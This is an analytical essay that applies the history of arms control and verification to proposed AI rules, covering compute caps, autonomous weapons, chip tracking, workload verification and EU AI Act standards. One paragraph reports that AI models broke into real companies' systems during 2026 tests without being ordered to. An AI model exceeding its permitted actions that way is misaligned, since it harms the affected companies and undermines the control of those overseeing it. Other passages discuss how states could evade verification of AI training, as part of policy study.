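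Their account builds on work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both consider a weapon's effectiveness the most important factor. Watts, who looks at regulation of every kind, finds that armies resist limits on weapons they already use widely, and that powerful states often try to suppress weapons that threaten their position but rarely succeed. Two popes banned the crossbow, which let a peasant kill a knight, but Europe's armies adopted it. Crootof studies only complete bans and pays more attention to how states write them and who joins. She would not call a ban successful if the countries that make or use the weapon stayed out, even if nearly every other country ratified it.

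### The rule that submarines could not obey

Under the old law of naval war, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship and let it surrender. It could sometimes sink the merchant ship, but only after providing for the crew's safety. A large surface ship could do all this. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

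German submarines mostly followed the rule in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile and to ram submarines on the surface. In February 1915, after Britain had in effect blockaded Germany, the Germans declared a war zone around the British Isles and said they would sink merchant ships there without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused.

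In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany limited its submarine attacks somewhat for a time, but in January 1917 it dropped all limits. By April the United States was at war with Germany.

Governments tried again after the war. Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others refused, so treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rule. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to obey the rule. By then even an unarmed merchant ship could radio a submarine's position to British warships, and Germany loosened the order within weeks. The United States, which had protested strongly in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

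The rule was designed for surface ships. It required submarine crews to give up what made their vessels useful, and it let the enemy take advantage of those who complied. A rule that a person must approve every drone strike by radio could fail in the same way, because an enemy could prevent those strikes by jamming the link. Limits that a commander sets before launch, such as a small search area and a short flight, would be less vulnerable to jamming. The Red Cross proposes such limits, but it also wants someone to be able to switch the weapon off, which depends on the link.

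### Whether early limits do worse

The appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's paper lists 44 attempts at arms control and grades each one. It does not record which attempts came before the harm, but the case histories allow a rough count. An attempt counts here as preventive if the weapon had not yet done serious harm, in war or in testing, by the first date listed. A rule that keeps weapons out of a place counts as preventive if they had not yet done harm there, and all other attempts count as reactive.

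The count leaves out seven attempts from before 1868, six agreements that only limit numbers or exports, and a general rule against needless suffering, which doesn't mention any specific weapon.

| | Held | Held partly or for a time | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive (18) | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Reactive (12) | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Reactive limits held more often than preventive ones, at 83% compared with 61%. But there are few cases, and some of the coding is debatable. Germ weapons count as reactive because of Japan's attacks in China, and expanding bullets because British troops had already used them in colonial wars. Counting both as preventive would narrow the gap to 80% compared with 65%. The grades are also generous. Scharre and Lamberth call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful" despite the huge Soviet programme, and they graded the landmine ban before five countries left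 it.

All four preventive failures began at the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907. Of the 12 preventive limits since 1945, ten held and two lasted for years before collapsing. Five of the ten, however, kept weapons out of places such as Antarctica and the seabed, where few governments badly wanted them. Of the other 13 preventive limits in the table, only six held.

The type of rule seems to matter more than its timing. Complete bans did much better than rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others, which did badly whether they came early or late. The submarine rules, the 1907 rule on bombing undefended towns and the 1980 rules on landmines all failed, and the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons had mixed results.

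Diplomats have sometimes written a complete ban and put the exceptions in the definitions. States that join the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions promise "never under any circumstances" to use them, but the treaty's definition leaves out certain shells with a few guided submunitions, which Australia wanted to keep. Such detailed exceptions are risky for a new technology because nobody can predict the details of how it will work. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise drafters of early bans to define a weapon by its purpose, as the protocol on blinding lasers does.

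### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Most weapons use technology that also has civilian uses, which can make cheating easier to hide. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why this ruins some agreements and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

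If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also used in many other products, a close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one in a drone factory may learn how the army's other drones work and how a company makes its best-selling product.

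| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships: agreements that states checked from outside |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites after 1970, drones since 2006: talks or proposals, but no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed over time. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it, and five were neutral. Four of the five episodes in the dead zone produced no agreement. The fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

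Their best evidence comes from technologies that moved between zones while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. The United States wanted inspections to tell the missiles from the space rockets, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

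Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so in 1978 the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. The Americans refused. They had similar suspicions about Soviet spacecraft, but by 1984 they thought inspections could reveal too much about their own.

The theory fits these cases well, but Vaynman and Volpe graded the evidence themselves, knowing how each case had ended. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them, although it is unclear whether any government ever wanted one. They also aimed only to isolate the effect of technology, and accept that politics and the balance of power matter.

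### Whether treaties change what states do

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Their search covered 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to an account on the Democracy Without Borders website.

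Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not, though treaties with enforcement mechanisms were an exception. These findings fit Scharre and Lamberth's point about retaliation, since a country that breaks a trade agreement can expect tariffs in return. They also make the proposals on autonomous weapons look less likely to work, since few include any penalty.

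An average across such different subjects is weak evidence about any one treaty, and a study that finds no effect may have had too little data. But the result seems to conflict with Scharre and Lamberth's appendix, where most limits since 1945 succeed. Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states behaved as the rule required, while Hoffman and colleagues ask whether the treaty made them do so, and states can comply fully with a treaty that has no effect on their behavior.

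A treaty can seem more effective than it is because states tend to join the treaties they already mean to obey, which is called a selection effect. Suppose that eight of ten countries have no interest in a weapon and join a treaty against it, while the other two stay out and build it. The treaty would seem to work because only the countries outside it have the weapon, even though all ten would have done the same without it. Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, if the countries with the most serious problem are the ones that join.

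Researchers have had this difficulty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarised 13 statistical studies of it in 2016. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the US think tank CSIS. In their own analysis, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for selection and still linked membership to fewer weapons programmes. But nearly every country belongs to the treaty and only about ten have ever built a bomb, so a few cases can decide the result.

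Supporters of the NPT point out that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains. North Korea, the only country to withdraw, tested its first bomb after leaving. Supporters also argue that inspections reassure neighbours who might otherwise start their own programmes. If so, the treaty may have changed the behaviour of countries that never considered cheating.

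The most convincing evidence comes from states that gave up weapons they had wanted, such as the United States with its blinding laser and members of the landmine treaty with their stored mines. A promise by countries with no autonomous weapons programme would be much weaker evidence.

### Three rules for AI

These factors give different answers for three rules that people have proposed for AI. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

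| Factor | Human control of nuclear launch | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Cap on training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states would give up | Little | Possibly a lot | A great deal |
| Fear of the harm | High and widely shared | Disputed | Disputed |
| Clarity of the line | Clear for the launch itself, unclear for advice | Fairly clear | Clear, but soon out of date |
| Obeying under pressure | Fairly easy | Hard when the enemy jams radio links | Easy for a company, costly in a race |
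| Checks from outside | Very poor | Poor | Fair for large data centres |
| Who must take part | Nine nuclear states | Dozens of states, and armed groups | Mainly the United States and China, for now |
| Likely result | Would probably hold, but might change little | Would hold mainly among states that don't want the weapons | Could hold for a time if both powers wanted it |

A rule that only people may launch nuclear weapons has a good chance of holding because states have their own reasons to obey it. Scharre and Lamberth think a rival probably could not observe how a country uses AI in its nuclear command system. Most agreements would fail under that condition, but it matters less here because a government that hands the decision to software mainly raises its own risk of starting a war by accident. A country that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders might still want automatic retaliation.

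The line is also less clear than it looks. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI system's warning is formally in control but may have little basis for overruling it. A rule that covered only the final order would be easy to follow, partly because it would not address that problem.

The ban on autonomous weapons that target people would draw a simpler line than most rules on the use of force, because it would forbid a whole category rather than require soldiers to judge each situation. But it would apply to drones, which Vaynman and Volpe put in the dead zone, and the forbidden part could be a few lines of code. Armies can make such drones cheaply and may need them when jamming cuts off their operators. Fear of retaliation might help the ban hold, since neither side wants autonomous weapons targeting its own soldiers, but only if each side could tell what the other was using.

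Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could instead ban something visible, such as all small armed drones, whatever their software. Inspectors could check compliance much more easily. But armies that depend on drones with human operators would lose those too, so they would want the ban even less.

A cap on training computation has the opposite problem to the launch rule. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI in general to fail because nobody can tell military from civilian software without inspecting it, and inspection would expose too much. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the computing used for frontier models fits their scheme less well, since a training cluster is a physical object with thousands of advanced chips. Outsiders are more likely to find one than to find a change in a drone's code.

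The cap's greatest weakness is how much states would have to give up. It would restrict medicine and business software along with weapons, to prevent a harm that has never happened. It also depends on a technical number, which Scharre and Lamberth advise against in early rules. Its prospects would improve sharply if Washington and Beijing both came to fear losing control of superintelligence, but better inspections would not be enough without that fear.

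Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states regulate behaviour when they cannot check capabilities. For example, they could agree never to use AI to attack hospitals, whatever models they own. Outsiders can often see an attack, though they may struggle to prove who ordered it or whether AI was involved. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can respond only after the damage is done. Responding that late may be tolerable after a cyberattack on one hospital, but not after a nuclear launch or a loss of control over superintelligence.

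### Whether old weapons are a guide to AI

Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways but argues that comparing them can still be useful. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, we can learn from finding out why.

Scharre and Lamberth prefer to compare AI with the industrial technology of the late 19th century. An agreement to fight without industrial technology would have been absurd, but governments could still restrict particular weapons, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, with some success. This took a great deal of diplomacy. The leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 of the years between 1874 and 1938, and several of the rules they made collapsed in wartime.

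A deeper objection is that all these theories explain what governments choose to do, and assume that weapons do only what their owners intend. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests, although nobody had ordered them to attack a real target. A state could obey an AI treaty in good faith and still cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent, because its engineers missed a mistake in training.

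The rules on reactor accidents are a closer precedent for that danger than any weapons ban, but they mainly cover what governments do after an accident. The objection is weaker for the other two rules, because a government decides whether to connect software to its missiles or send out a drone that hunts people. The history of arms control is a better guide to whether governments will keep an agreement on frontier models than to whether keeping it will make people safe.

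## Whether rules on AI can be checked and kept up to date

Before a government agrees to a rule that would slow its AI industry or make it give up a weapon, it will want to know how it could catch a rival that cheated and whether the rule would still make sense in a few years. The answers depend on what the rule limits.

### What outsiders can see

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Satellites can photograph the buildings without anyone's permission, and the cooling equipment usually gives them away. Smaller sites are harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* describes three sizes, measured in Nvidia's H100 chips:

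| Chips | Power | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside a building that would normally be too small to need them |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But governments can also hide large sites, and the paper does not rule out secret ones with as many as 100,000 chips.

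Researchers can also trace AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI, a research group, has done this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have ordinary owners too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

How much the missing chips matter depends on how much training a rule allows. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. By the arithmetic behind the treaty's 16-chip limit, a site with 1,000 chips could reach that number in about 11 days, and it would be hard to tell from a supermarket in satellite images. The same site would need about 30 years to exceed 10²⁷ calculations, the loosest cap among the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*. A strict cap is therefore much harder to police, and any cap has to become stricter as training methods improve. A cheat could also split one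 large run among several small data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

It would be easier to follow new chips from the factory than to search for them later. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. If inspectors tracked every new chip to a declared site, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began.

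### What they mostly cannot see

The software in a weapon leaves none of these signs. *AI Verification*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions proposals for safety standards, for bans on uses such as autonomous weapons, and for limits on which decisions AI may make. An inspector could test a weapon against a safety standard if the army handed it over. But to find out whether people or AI make the decisions in battle, the inspector would have to watch the army fight, and the army could load different software the next day.

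The best evidence would probably be the weapon's own record of each attack, including any approval by an operator. But the army would hold those records and could withhold or forge them. Without them, outsiders would depend on captured weapons, defectors and suspicious patterns. For example, drones that kept hitting soldiers where jamming had cut every radio link might be choosing their own targets, or their operators might be steering them through fibre-optic cables.

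Outsiders have difficulty checking how an army uses a frontier model, because the army can use the same servers to draft letters and to rank targets. Examining the model may not help much. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### How to check a data centre without reading its secrets

Suppose China has declared a data centre and promised not to use it for banned training. American inspectors want proof, but China doesn't want them to see its models or its customers' data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six overlapping layers of checks, so a cheat would have to fool several at once. Some use security features inside the chips, taps on network cables and sensors that measure power. Others depend on people, such as whistleblowers.

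The hardware checks would work roughly like this:

1. The operator declares every job the chips do, such as answering chatbot users from Monday to Friday.
2. A device on the network records a fingerprint of the data that enters and leaves.
3. Inspectors choose a few declared jobs and rerun them on secure machines that both sides trust, to see whether they get the recorded results.
4. Sensors show how hard the chips worked, so that inspectors can check whether the declared jobs account for all of it.

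Researchers are still developing the parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for the network device. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses a problem in the third step, which is that the same job can give slightly different results each time because AI chips do many rough calculations in parallel. A cheat could blame a mismatch on this noise or hide messages in it, but could do neither if a rerun had to match exactly.

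*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports measurements of the electric current that a chip drew during training, ordinary AI use and other computing. In some recordings, training was hidden inside a job declared as ordinary use, which an inspector would need to catch. The measurements came from a single chip, whereas a frontier cluster has thousands.

In April, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware-based methods by how close they were to use. These are some of them:

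| Method | What it would do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Show what is in a declared building | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Show that a large cluster is running | Usable now for rough checks |
| Location check by software | Time a chip's replies to several servers to estimate where it is | Near-term |
| Proof of training | Show that a model came from the declared run | Needs research |
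| Meter inside the chip | Count the chip's calculations | Needs research |
| Off-switch inside the chip | Stop the chip unless someone keeps renewing its licence | Needs research |
| Joint control | Prevent a run from starting until several governments have approved it electronically | Speculative |

The verification methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. For instance, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

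Governments could agree a treaty before then, but an early one would cost more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres, and that better tools would let them reopen. Research on checking could therefore make a treaty more acceptable by making it cheaper to obey.

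Researchers also need to know what governments want to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from a company that builds verification tools, asks governments and AI companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, start by turning broad goals into specific claims. It might be possible to check the claim that "this cluster did no training in March", but it is impossible to check "we develop AI safely".

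### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

As Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political rather than seismological judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and each visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required visits. The Soviet Union went on testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

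Both sides in the American debate over a nuclear test ban could cite science. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret. Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training, with opponents treating every imaginable trick as proof that nobody can check the treaty. The technical evidence will help, but governments will still have to decide how much cheating they could tolerate.

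### How likely detection has to be

The two-state game gives a rough answer. A state that cheats while its rival restrains gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and that the penalty is *F*. A cheat can then expect 4 − *pF*. Restraint is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, or *pF* ≥ 1.

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Even certain detection is not enough |
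| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |

This reasoning applies to the dispute of 1963. If a country hid one test among 12 suspicious tremors in a year, three visits chosen at random would have a 25% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 58% chance. With a penalty of 2, seven visits are enough but three are not. Raising the penalty to 4 makes three just enough. The 12 tremors are invented, but in general, governments that cannot agree on more inspections could try to agree on heavier penalties.

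False alarms make cheating harder to deter, because a state that obeys the rule may also be penalised. If inspectors wrongly accuse an innocent state 10% of the time, a penalty of twice the gain from cheating works only if they catch a guilty state at least 60% of the time. A sensor that reports every busy data centre as a violation therefore doesn't deter cheating, even though it catches every real violation.

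Combining two detection methods that each have a 30% chance of catching a violation raises the chance to 51%, provided they fail independently. Methods often fail together, however. For example, a computing cluster inside a mountain would escape both satellites and aircraft.

Slow violations are also easier to detect because there is more time to find them. A check with a 10% chance of detecting a violation each month has a 52% chance of detecting it within seven months. Such a check might catch a country building a secret data centre, but it would probably miss an 11-day training run or a change to a drone's code.

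The calculation is least reassuring for superintelligence. The gain from cheating might be far more than 1, and a state that won the race might be too powerful to punish. Detection would help only if it came in time to stop the project. Daley writes that the other side gets "information, not a warning" if it discovers a banned run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

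Records that show a training run stayed below a limit can also show how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, where it is short of equipment and which sites do secret work. A government that fears revealing this will share less. Its rival will then have more doubts and ask for more access, which will make the first government more afraid of spying.

Better AI could make this worse, because it can draw more conclusions from the same records. A government has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data in five years as well as today. As a partial remedy, Daley suggests designing monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six narrow tasks, but not for a whole treaty with a hostile government.

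The two countries could test methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent about two decades developing ways to monitor nuclear tests, and negotiators later built on its work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. AI researchers would have to move much faster. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is fairly optimistic that, with enough preparation, checking AI rules would be no harder than the nuclear checks that have worked. It recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to.

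The agreement Daley examines would only require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither country would have to stop development, so each would have less to gain by cheating. Such a rule would be easier to check than a strict cap, though it would prevent much less.

### Technical standards as rules made in advance

Governments can also decide in advance how companies must build, test and document AI systems. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act of 2024 sets general duties, such as managing quality and risk, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

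Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but a standard can still work much like a law. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal duties that the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it meets those duties.

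This gives a lot of influence to technical committees that few voters have heard of. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these committees work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A standard can also become binding through purchasing. If the Pentagon bought only models that had passed a particular test, every vendor that wanted its business would have to pass, even if Congress did nothing. The testing methods that the White House ordered in June 2026 could lead to such a rule. But the Pentagon could drop the rule just as easily, because no statute would require it.

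The EU's standards for its AI Act are late. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the standards were missing, and postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, became official only in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That month the Commission proposed changes to speed up standard-setting, according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

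The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, with comments from companies and others, and finished it in July 2025. It covers transparency and copyright, with a chapter on safety and security for the most powerful models. The code was much quicker to write than the standards, but a company that follows it does not get the same presumption that it has obeyed the law.

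The legal duties behind the code have been binding since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These enforcement powers are an advantage over Washington's voluntary framework because they let the EU demand answers from unwilling companies.

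The EU's rules are still hard to check. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but Ansari notes that regulators rely on the developer's own figure and have no independent technical way to confirm it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

### Why these rules leave out armies

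The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to member states, and the Act's drafters considered international law a better way to regulate weapons in war. Governments were also reluctant to show civilian regulators how their armies work.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on what a system is for, not on who makes it. A company that sells a model to the European public must obey the Act for that product even if an army also buys it, but the Act does not govern how the army uses it on the battlefield. If the police later adopt the army's surveillance software, the Act can apply to the police's use of it.

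Europe has detailed rules for software that screens job applicants, but neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty regulates whether a machine may choose a human target. Civilian standards could still help indirectly, because an army can use their tests for reliability or record-keeping even if no law requires it to.

### How much AI could change in two years

OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract within days, whereas the CCW's experts have two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons.

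One measure of how much AI might change in that time is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involved software. At that rate, it would double 6.7 times in 24 months, growing about a hundredfold. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, so a hundredfold increase would extend this to tasks that take more than a year of full-time work.

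This is an extrapolation, and small changes in the rate make a big difference:

| Doubling time | Increase over 24 months |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | About 100-fold |
| 135 days (2025) | About 42-fold |
| 185 days (2024) | About 15-fold |
| 210 days (earlier average) | About 11-fold |

The older rates come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). They show that progress has sped up, which is a reason to expect the present rate to change too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

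The figures also cover tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse when the task required judgement. When METR, which made the measurements, asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A hundredfold longer time horizon does not make a weapon a hundred times more dangerous, because drones also depend on cameras, batteries and factories, which improve more slowly. The calculation is more useful as a warning to people drafting rules for frontier models, who could spend two years on tests that the next models pass easily.

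### Limits that states can tighten without a new treaty

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996 for richer countries.

They could move quickly because the protocol has two procedures for change. Governments control new chemicals through amendments, such as the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which bind only the countries that ratify them. They can tighten the limit on a chemical the protocol already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every member about six months later without ratification. If consensus fails, an adjustment can pass with a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. In practice they have always reached consensus, perhaps partly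 because no country could count on a veto. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, so members have recent evidence when they meet.

An AI treaty could use the same design. The main text would ban training runs above a threshold, and an annex would set the threshold, which members could lower by a large majority. The EU already does something similar, since the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note.

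When rules can be updated only by consensus, a single member can block a change. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, update their control lists this way. Other members have accused Russia of blocking updates on its own, according to Wasil and colleagues.

The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Scientists could measure the damage, governments could count the chemicals in tonnes, and companies were developing substitutes they could sell. The United States and China would also be reluctant to let other countries vote on limits for their AI companies.

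Even the Montreal procedure might be too slow. With a yearly meeting followed by a six-month delay, a change could take up to 18 months. If training methods improved threefold a year, a cap would loosen about fivefold in that time. A technical body could make small changes between meetings within a range approved by governments, but governments would have to trust it.

### Wording that lasts

Drafters can also choose words that will cover future technology. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) argues that drafters often try to remove every ambiguity, but that this can make a rule harder to apply to something new. Some flexible wording leads lawyers to the same conclusion, even about an unprecedented technology on which governments' interests conflict, while other flexible wording leads to disputes. Canfil tested this theory in an experiment with 450 legal professionals, who spent 10,000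 hours writing and defending their opinions. An experiment cannot fully reproduce the pressure on a government lawyer whose army already owns the weapon in question, so Canfil also studied how the law dealt with two new chemical weapons, a "super tear gas" and the nerve agents known as novichok.

The history of novichok nerve agents shows the value of broad wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, so it banned these agents before they were on the lists that tell inspectors what to look for. After a novichok attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, members added the agents to the lists in 2019 without a new treaty.

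The flexibility of the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is less helpful, because each army can decide what is appropriate. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply to any targeting software, including software nobody has written yet. States could still argue over whether an operator had really chosen the target, but a new model alone would not reopen the question of what the rule covers.
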